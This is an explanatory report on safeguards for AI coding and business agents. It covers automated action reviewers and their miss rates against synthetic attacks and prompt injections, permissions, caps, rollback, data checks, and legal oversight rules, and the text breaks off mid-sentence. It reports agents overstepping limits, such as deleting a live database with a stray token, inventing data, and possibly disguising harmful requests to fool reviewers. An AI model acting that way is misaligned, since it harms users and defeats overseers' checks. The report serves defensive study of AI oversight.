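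Clearer records of permission may help. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether reviewer models respected permissions recorded in access-control software. One small model approved 258 of 436 forbidden requests, while a larger model from the same family approved one. A capable reviewer can apparently follow explicit permissions very well, but permission records don't show how much a user meant to allow with a vague instruction such as "clean up".

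### Why the published miss rates differ so much

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, on a two-week test with synthetic attacks. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Overall, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

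Part of that improvement could come from tuning the reviewer to the attacks Apollo had shared. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the new one would have missed about 7.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind.

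The fall from 12% to 7% is meaningful because Apollo used the same collection of attacks before and after. The 17% miss rate from March can't be compared with the 7% from August because they come from different tests.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
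| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 cases of overreach, mostly from ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Apollo Research, before August | Synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% |
| Anthropic's experiment with testers, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

A reviewer's miss rate depends as much on the test cases as on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of obvious dangers and 60% of ambiguous ones. It would miss 7.8% of the dangers in a test where one in ten was ambiguous, and 31% in a test where half were. Neither figure would predict its miss rate at a company with a different mix of requests.

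The tests also differ in what they count and in the reviewer they used. Ji and colleagues counted file edits that the reviewer never checked as misses, because users would suffer the consequences either way. Anthropic warns against using the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary work, since Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses.

To measure progress, Anthropic or an outside evaluator would have to test each new version on the same cases, keep some of them secret, and report the results separately for obvious and ambiguous dangers.

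### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

Some commands look harmless because the harmful code is in a file they run. A "clean" command, meant to clear out temporary files, might delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on how each project defines it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automated reviewers handle such cases.

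One test used auto mode's rules and two-stage check inside Claude Code, but with another company's model as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. Across 682 coding tasks with various dangers, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when every command ran without approval. In 102 tasks where a tool the user had asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file, 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without approval.

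Wu and colleagues then replaced the reviewer with their own, which used the same model but read a report of what each command had done in an isolated copy of the system. Harm fell to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and 6.9% on the second. Their reviewer blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions of the second set's tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode's check.

Wu and colleagues had an interest in showing that their system was better, and they built the second set to expose this weakness. Their results also provide little evidence about Anthropic's own reviewer model. But the comparison inside Claude Code kept both models the same, so it is good evidence that better information can matter more than a better reviewer.

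### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can change certain files but normally can't use the internet. Auto-review checks only its requests to go beyond those limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to proceed after four of those refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, people would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

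OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes several differences from auto mode.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions except reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the tools' results |
| Limit on repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session, then the user approves actions | Three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends |
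| Overreach missed in the company's own test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Auto-review's reviewer receives tool results and can occasionally look up missing facts, so it has a better chance of noticing that an agent has chosen the wrong target. It also reads more text that an attacker could have written. OpenAI reports that the reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three serious categories. Across all categories, including deletion and tampering, it caught 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the others were too minor to block.

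The two companies' miss rates for overreach don't show which reviewer is better, for the same reason that Anthropic's own rates can't be compared with each other. Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same prompt injections, and Claude Code did better, but the test didn't cover overreach.

Another problem with OpenAI's measure of false alarms is that it treats users' approvals as correct. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had already approved. If users had approved some of those requests without reading them, the measure would count any correct refusal of them as a false alarm.

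Auto-review also does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox, so the agent could still ruin files it has permission to edit. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled the reviewer. They add that auto-review is not a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look routine.

### From an optional preview to the default

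Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), as a preview for business customers on the Team plan. Anthropic's own *Auto mode for Claude Code* still advised using it in isolated environments.

Less than five months later, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall confirms in *PSA* (2026) that the change took effect on August 14. Users could switch back, and those who had set a different default kept it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, later versions start in auto mode on every plan when a person uses them in a terminal or the editor VS Code. Sessions started from scripts and those set up for US health-privacy rules still began with manual approval in November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

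On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before it became the default for their organizations.

The evidence for this extension is thinner. Anthropic tested auto mode internally and with outside attackers before the August change and says it used the findings to strengthen all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. Auto mode exempts project edits because programmers usually keep old versions of their files, but an email can't be undone once a customer has read it. Anthropic could strengthen the evidence by publishing miss and false alarm rates for tasks such as sending messages, changing calendars and making purchases.

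### Can a model check another model?

A reviewer that resembles the agent may make the same mistakes. At launch, auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which users could also choose as the agent, so the model could be reviewing its own proposals. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) acknowledges a related risk in its own method, because models that evaluate text can favor output like their own.

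Giving the reviewer a separate job partly solves this problem. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic goes further by hiding the agent's arguments from the reviewer. But neither measure helps if the agent and the reviewer both wrongly believe a command is harmless.

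The 52 real cases are few but useful here because Claude agents proposed all of the actions, so the 17% already reflects any tendency of the reviewer to share their misjudgments. Synthetic cases may understate the problem because they don't necessarily resemble the mistakes Claude makes.

A reviewer from a different company than the agent might share fewer of its errors, but it would still lack any facts it wasn't given. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent and reviewer came from different companies, and most of the tasks with hidden dangers still ended in harm.

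Another objection is that people stop watching once a model approves actions for them. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told her that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If the automated reviewer had missed something at 11 p.m., the engineer might not have found out for six hours.

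Agents that run longer have more chances to do harm, which could cancel out the benefit of a lower miss rate. In Anthropic's experiment, people allowed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, so at those rates, agents in auto mode would have to propose nearly eight times as many of them before the total harm was equal. The increase in work so far seems much smaller. Anthropic says business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although they may have been more productive anyway.

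Anthropic replies to these objections that auto mode should be compared with the way people actually review, not with a person who reads every prompt. Auto mode did better on that comparison in both Anthropic's experiment with testers and its data from real sessions. This is the right comparison for choosing a default, since many users would otherwise click through the prompts or turn them off. It doesn't settle what a hospital or bank should do if it can pay attentive experts and give them independent information. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

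The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some of the users it features do so. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, because he remains responsible for what happens.

This advice works only if the user knows in advance that a session is risky. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it deleted the live database, so its user had no obvious reason to switch modes. A standing rule is more dependable. Claude Code users can require an approval prompt for particular kinds of command, and these rules apply before the action goes to the automated reviewer. A rule covering every storage deletion could have sent the PocketOS request to a person for approval, but that person would still have had to notice that it was for the wrong volume.

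## Limiting what agents can do, undoing it and checking the data first

Some safeguards depend less on human attention than approval does, because they limit what the agent can do, hold back its actions, reverse them or check its data first.

### Narrow permissions and isolated environments

An agent needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, to use most services. Under the principle of least privilege, it gets only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle at five levels, which for the shop's agent might mean:

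- Tools: the agent has an ordering tool but no payroll tool.
- Calls: it can place an order only at a step that requires one.
- Details: it can order only from three approved suppliers.
- Data: it receives stock counts without customers' names.
- Delegation: a second agent that it starts to compare prices cannot place orders.

Narrow permissions block actions outside their limits, whatever led the agent to attempt them, including flawed data or a prompt injection. A token that worked only for web addresses would have saved PocketOS's database. But permissions don't prevent mistakes within their limits, such as ordering too much coffee from an approved supplier. Permissions can also combine across agents, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, together they can leak the records.

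Checking a permission takes almost no time. The bigger drawbacks are the effort of writing the rules and the legitimate work they block. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the task requires them, and that existing research hasn't solved how to specify the rules.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites RTBAS, a system that adjusts its approval requests to the estimated risk. In tests, RTBAS prevented every targeted attack with a 2% loss of usefulness. But researchers have no agreed way to compare such systems. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks stopped.

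Isolation confines an agent to a sandbox or a separate copy of the system, so its mistakes stay there unless it finds a way out, as PocketOS's agent did with a stray token. Isolation doesn't protect the contents of the sandbox. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleanup command that stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted many files there. Copying also takes time, and in the paper's system the delay before a command starts grows with the amount of material to copy.

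### Caps on spending, volume and rate

A cap limits the total an agent can do in a given period. Suppose a fault makes the shop's agent order $900 of coffee every minute, and the manager notices after three hours. Without a cap, the agent would have ordered $162,000 of coffee by then.

| Limit | Orders before she notices | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | $162,000 |
| Six orders an hour | 18 | $16,200 |
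| $5,000 a day | 5 | $4,500 |

With a spending cap, the manager can calculate the most she could lose before discovering a problem:

largest loss = cap per period × number of periods that the detection delay touches

The daily cap resets at midnight, so if the fault begins at 10 p.m. and she notices at 1 a.m., the agent can place ten orders instead of five. A cap on any 24-hour period would avoid this. If ten agents each have their own $5,000 cap, they can together lose $50,000 a day, so agents that share a budget need a shared cap.

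A cap adds no delay until the agent reaches it. Then it also stops legitimate work, such as ordering the extra stock the shop needs in the week before a holiday. Setting the cap higher avoids this but increases the possible loss.

A cap also limits only what it counts, so a spending cap doesn't restrict deletions or emails. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military agents, proposes a budget for irreversible effects in general. Each action would get a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent would have to pause for a person's authorization when its total reached the limit. If an email scored 0.1 and the limit was 1, the agent would pause after ten emails, however harmless each one looked. Someone would have to choose the scores.

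A trading error at Citigroup shows what happens when a cap is missing. On May 2, 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order worth $444 billion. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank's British regulators, describes two kinds of limit in the trading software: hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could dismiss.

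The order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them for hard blocks. The software displayed 18 alerts at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling through the rest. A hard block applied to each stock at $2 billion, but none applied to the order's total value. FCA (2024), the other regulator's notice, lists 349 stocks in the order, an average of about $1.3 billion each, which is below that limit. Citigroup later cut the limit per stock to $250 million.

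The FCA says in its announcement of the fine that the controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the other $189 billion through to a trading program. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and canceled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it.

The program was designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. This probably limited the damage more than the alerts did, because less than 1% of the $189 billion had sold when the trader canceled. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded, in a case that Citigroup settled, that a hard block on total value would have stopped the whole order. A person made the mistake, but the same block would work on an order from an AI agent.

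### Drafts, dry runs and delays

A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it, and a draft holds the action until someone or something approves it. Cordon, the system that Chen, Dong and colleagues built, treats a whole task as a draft:

1. Changes to files go into a temporary copy, where the agent can read and build on them.
2. Messages and other actions with outside effects wait in an outbox.
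3. Software checks the changes and waiting actions together, including which data they came from.
4. If they pass, the software makes the changes and releases the actions. Otherwise, it discards them.

This can catch harm that isn't visible in any single step. In one of their examples, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but together they could leak the key.

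Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods modeled on existing safeguards stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. However, the researchers designed the tasks and adapted the competing methods themselves. Because every task was risky, the test also couldn't measure a false alarm rate. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

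The average risky task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when someone approved the flagged actions. When someone rejected them, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the tasks ended early. Judging by these figures, each approval took only 12 or 13 seconds. A reviewer at 80% load would take an average of 75 seconds to respond, which would raise the average task time to about 94 seconds.

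Drafts also don't suit work that depends on outside replies. For example, an agent can't find out whether a supplier will accept an order until it sends the order.

Delayed execution lets an action go ahead unless someone cancels it in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the user of medium-risk actions and giving them a brief period, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Such a short delay helps only someone who is already watching. A manager who checks the log every half hour would see only one action in 60 in time to cancel it. With a 30-minute delay she would see them all in time, but every action would take effect half an hour late.

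### Backups, compensating actions and what nobody can undo

If a harmful change has already taken effect, the next option is to restore an earlier version or a backup. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: the system has a full record of that state, whoever is responsible for the action can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

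Even then, restoring an old version can destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then made another edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The tests used small files created for the purpose, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

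Restoring can be very fast if the system has prepared for it. Cordon discarded an agent's changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly in all 15 trials. An ordinary Git restore command took 11 milliseconds and left stray files behind, and the task could not continue correctly in any trial. Keeping copies takes storage and time beforehand. A company can be confident in a backup only if it has practiced restoring from it.

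When restoring the earlier state is impossible, an agent may be able to compensate, for example by returning an unwanted order. In 1987, database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described a systematic way to do this, called a saga. Each step has a counter-step, and if the task fails, software runs the counter-steps in reverse order. An agent that ordered coffee and then booked a van to collect it would cancel the van first and then the coffee. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent systems that apply similar ideas to AI agents. Compensation can cost money, and a counter-step can fail.

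Few researchers have worked on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Undo fails for some effects however good the software is:

- Disclosed data: deleting a leaked file doesn't remove other people's copies or make them forget what they read.
- Sent messages: a correction can follow a false cancellation notice, but the customer may already have bought from someone else.
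- Physical effects: a refund doesn't make spoiled milk fresh, and a hospital can't take back a drug that a patient has swallowed.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents, considers whether the data can be restored and whether the real-world consequences can be undone.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop suspends an agent when a measure such as orders per minute, spending or failed requests passes a threshold. This saves the time a person would take to notice the problem. If an agent places an order every two seconds, a limit of ten orders a minute would stop it after 20 seconds, compared with the manager's 90.

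Such a rule misses harm done by a single ordinary-looking action, such as one large order or a nine-second deletion. It can also stop agents that are working properly. If it did so once per 1,000 hours of an agent's work, a company running ten agents day and night would have a false stop about every four days.

Stopping an agent halfway can do harm. If the agent has paid a supplier but not yet recorded the payment, it may pay again after restarting. *Always-On Agents* describes duplicated irreversible actions of this kind. Cordon, software by Chen, Dong and colleagues, reduces the risk by giving each outside action an identifier so that it can detect repeats. If a crash interrupts a command, Cordon leaves the case to a person because it can't verify how far the command got. Designers therefore have to choose safe stopping points for each task. An agent should probably finish recording a payment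 before it halts, but it should stop deleting files at once.

A stop signal also has to reach every agent involved. Reid and colleagues warn that agents started by another agent may keep running after that agent stops. They recommend passing the signal down to these agents and giving each a time limit in case the signal fails.

There is little direct evidence on how well automatic stops work for AI agents. The Citigroup case illustrates the weakness of alerts that rely on people to respond. One monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team, covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. If the software had held those orders until someone responded, the outcome would have depended much less on who was at work that day.

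### Checking the data before acting

Caps and backups limit the damage from a wrong stock count, but checking the count first might prevent the damage. Software can make five kinds of check.

A freshness limit rejects data older than a set age. It adds almost no time, but it accepts a record that a software fault changed overnight, because the record looks new. Data can also become outdated after the check, so if an order waits overnight for approval, the software should check the stock again before sending the order.

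A plausible-range check rejects values that are unusually high or low, or that change too fast. If stock normally falls by no more than 20% a day, a drop from 1,200 bags to 12 would fail the check. The check would miss a mistaken drop of 15% and wrongly flag a real loss of stock in a flood.

Checking data against a second independent source can catch errors that look plausible. This may take seconds if the source is a delivery record, or ten minutes if someone has to count the stock on the shelf. Another AI model is a weaker choice. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Comparing their answers would therefore expose only about 40% of those errors.

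Provenance, a record of where data came from, lets an agent or a person judge how far to trust the data. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which an agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and four agents then spent four days looking for the contacts. A label showing that an agent had created the file without a source could have exposed the mistake. Provenance can also help with repairs. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that a company can trace which actions to correct when it finds a bad record.

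Finally, software can block an agent's action when sources conflict. Liu and colleagues found that agents often fail to stop on their own in such cases. The software needs to tolerate small differences, or it will block an order because two stock counts differ by one bag.

| Flawed data | Checks that can catch it | Checks that usually miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 40 bags recorded instead of 400 | Plausible range, second source | Freshness limit, provenance |
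| Outdated: last night's stock count | Freshness limit, newer second source | Plausible range |
| Missing: a phone order that nobody recorded | Second source, such as the supplier's list of orders | Freshness limit, plausible range, provenance |
| Misread: 12 cases taken for 12 bags | Plausible range, second source that states the unit | Freshness limit, provenance |
| Planted: a false claim in a supplier's catalog | Provenance, second source that the supplier doesn't control | Freshness limit, plausible range |

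The table omits refusing to act on conflicts because this works only after another check has revealed a conflict. The pairings are engineering judgment based on how each check works, and measuring how often each one succeeds would require experiments.

### Reserving people for the actions that need them

A company can combine these safeguards by asking how easily someone could undo each action and how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

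| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Run it and keep a log (edit a draft shopping list) | Check the data, keep a tested backup and delay the action (change every price on the website) |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Check the data, apply a cap and use an automated reviewer (order a little fresh milk) | Ask a person who has independent information, or withhold the permission (send customer records to another company) |

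The bottom right box needs the strictest controls. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detecting and undoing actions can't be enough when the harm is both irreversible and greater than a company is willing to accept. The agent must either lack permission to take the action or send it through a separate process with its own authorization. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that if an action must happen faster than a competent person can review it, the company has to either automate it without individual approval or not automate it.

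If people review only irreversible actions, whether they can keep up depends on how many there are. If ten agents took 600 actions an hour between them, and 0.8% were irreversible as in Anthropic's sample, there would be about five to review. One person could spend five minutes on each and be busy only 40% of the time. But if each agent acted every two seconds, there would be 144 irreversible actions an hour, which would take 12 hours to review at the same rate.

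Waghmare and Sufi tested a scheme that sorts an agent's actions into five classes, from those with no effect to irreversible ones, and refers the top three classes to a person. They tested it on recordings of 2,158 runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scheme also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, an action that could send data to an unapproved destination counts as irreversible. This includes opening a web page, because a web address can carry data.

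| When the system asks a person | Harmful actions it would pause, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| For every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to Waghmare and Sufi's scheme | 29 | 1,904 |

The scheme would have paused 11 more harmful actions, but only by treating web pages as a possible leak, and it didn't reduce the number of requests. Asking only about high-severity actions would have cut requests by 43% compared with asking about every change, but would have paused half as many harmful actions.

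A pause also helps only if the reviewer refuses the action. If reviewers blocked dangerous actions at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, they would stop about four of the 29. The recordings came from test attacks, so they don't show how well the scheme handles ordinary mistakes or flawed data.

Sorting the actions takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their classifications of 536 tools with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, his ratings matched the draft for only 75 and were stricter for 67. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes for financial agents and treats moving funds as irreversible. These classes, the 30-second cancellation period and the budget for irreversible effects are all design proposals, not test results. Zhu and Cai find the same imbalance in research on agents generally, where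 the evidence that agents can act in more places is stronger than the evidence that they can recover from mistakes. Many of the tests also take place in environments that researchers can reset.

Companies may weaken or drop even well-tested limits under commercial pressure. In SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg argues that companies want faster and more powerful agents, and when limits get in the way, "the business will win and governance will suffer". Citigroup's regulator had repeatedly criticized its trading controls in the four years before the $444 billion order. The bank's New York desk already had a hard block on an order's total value, but the desk that made the mistake did not.

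## What the law requires of human supervisors and what experts argue

A company under commercial pressure to drop a safeguard may keep it if the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, while US securities law requires automatic limits on trading.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the company that supplies such a system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The organization that uses the system (the deployer) may have to carry out some of the measures. Together, these must enable a supervisor to:

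- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and notice anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or something similar.

These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a provider could comply by having a person on the loop. A person over the loop who only reads weekly totals would find it hard to override the system "in any particular situation". The article doesn't limit how many requests a supervisor handles, or set a minimum review time or a share of mistakes the supervisor must catch.

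A provider might therefore comply with the law's wording even if its supervisor misses most mistakes. Knowing about automation bias, for example, protected Skitka's students only weakly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. Anthropic's testers would probably have passed a checklist, even though 86% of them approved a dangerous command.

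Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them independently missed 40% of false matches, both would miss only 16%. But the rule doesn't require them to use different evidence, and if they made the same mistakes because they were looking at the same blurred image, they would still miss 40%. The rule also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law, so that check may be absent when a false match could lead to an arrest.

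### Which agents the Act covers

A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. The fields concerned include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Another high-risk group is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act exempts some systems in the listed fields if they pose little risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task.

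The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them, according to a passage quoted in *EU AI Act FAQ*. The shop's coffee agent would not be high-risk, because buying stock isn't a listed use, but an agent that ranked job applicants for the shop probably would be. The law firm Arthur Cox says that providers must assess a system's intended use before they sell it, and that a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it yet. If the manager bought a general assistant and turned it into a hiring tool, her company could take on the provider's duties.

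The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, according to a passage quoted by Enzai, which sells AI governance software. Under that reading, a company couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent collected job applications, another scored them and a third sent rejections, the three would count as a single hiring system. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidance.

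Whether Article 14 applies to an agent therefore depends on the field it works in, not on its speed or what it has permission to delete. The article would probably not cover a general coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

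Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private company's hiring agent that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years. Few agents go unchanged for that long, but it isn't clear whether replacing an agent's model would count as a significant design change.

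The regulation also relaxed a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Automatic limits in securities markets

US regulators had to deal with share trading faster than people could review long before AI agents existed. In 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. These brokers must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, its price or size looks wrong, or it appears to be a duplicate.

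The rule lets software check each order without a person's approval. People must set the limits, monitor trades and review the controls, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Brokers can still break the rule, which was already in force when Knight Capital's router ran out of control.

Exchanges also limit how fast prices can move. A stock can't trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. Trading stops for the rest of the day if the fall reaches 20%.

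A trading pause gives people time to check what is happening before they react. But only large price movements trigger a market-wide halt. The false tweet about the White House moved the S&P 500 by about 1%, far too little to trigger one. Pauses can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

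These rules would be hard to adapt to AI agents in general. Share orders are all measured in shares and dollars and pass through a limited number of brokers and exchanges, but an agent's emails, deletions and bookings have no common unit, and no single intermediary handles them all.

The market access rule offers a useful precedent for who should block a dangerous action. It requires a broker to check orders even when a customer's program created them. A similar rule for agents could require a hosting company to delay the deletion of a live database, whether or not the customer had read a permission prompt.

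### Singapore's guidance on agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organizations to restrict an agent's tools and access in advance and to require a person's approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking over time whether human oversight still works.

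The framework applies to agents in any field, so it would cover the coffee agent that Article 14 leaves out. But it is voluntary, and each organization has to decide which actions are significant enough to need approval.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to judge whether a supervisor has real control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The two philosophers developed their account with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. It has two conditions:

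- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: people can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible.

Suppose the manager spends 75 minutes a day approving 300 actions, at 15 seconds each. She wants enough coffee on the shelves and no waste. If a faulty record shows only 12 bags when the warehouse is full, the agent orders 1,188 more. Tracking fails even if she approves the order, because the agent responded to the false count and not to the actual stock, which is what matters to her. Checking the record against a second source could bring the agent's behavior back in line with her reasons, even if she never saw the order.

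Tracing requires more than her name beside all 300 approvals in the log. If she doesn't know that the agent relied on a single unchecked record, she lacks the understanding that the condition requires. The engineer who connected the agent to the record might have that understanding, in which case the order could be traced to him. Or he might know only that the record is unreliable, while the manager knows only that the warehouse is full.

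On this account, approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. For example, a car's emergency brake can meet both conditions without anyone approving each use, and an agent can fail both even if it waits for approval every time. The conditions are harder to use as a legal test because they don't specify how much a person must understand, or whose reasons count when the people involved want different things.

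### Green's case against required oversight

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the evidence shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and giving officials a reason to adopt it without fixing it.

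Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it.

A defender of Article 14 could argue that an unreliable check is better than none, particularly for someone wrongly refused a benefit who needs an official who can reverse the decision. That is a persuasive reason to keep the official's power to do so, but it doesn't answer Green's main objection, which is to treating an official's presence as proof that the system is safe to use.

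Green's proposal is harder to apply to agents. An agent may change every few months, so evidence about how well people supervise one version may not hold for the next. No public body normally reviews a private company's choice of software, but the company could still run an experiment like Anthropic's. His approach would also require asking whether the agent should have those powers at all.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts human oversight as a necessary safeguard but argues that the AI Act's version rests on doubtful assumptions about people's judgment, what they can know about a system and who is responsible.

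### Designing agents around the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human supervisors but argue that working with agents weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. They add that training could make this worse, because developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If a tired supervisor approves any summary that sounds confident, training on her approvals could teach the agent to write more confident summaries, which she would then check even less. They present this loop as a risk and don't measure it in a working product.

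They propose that developers and employers treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Besides breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, they suggest several changes to the work of approval:

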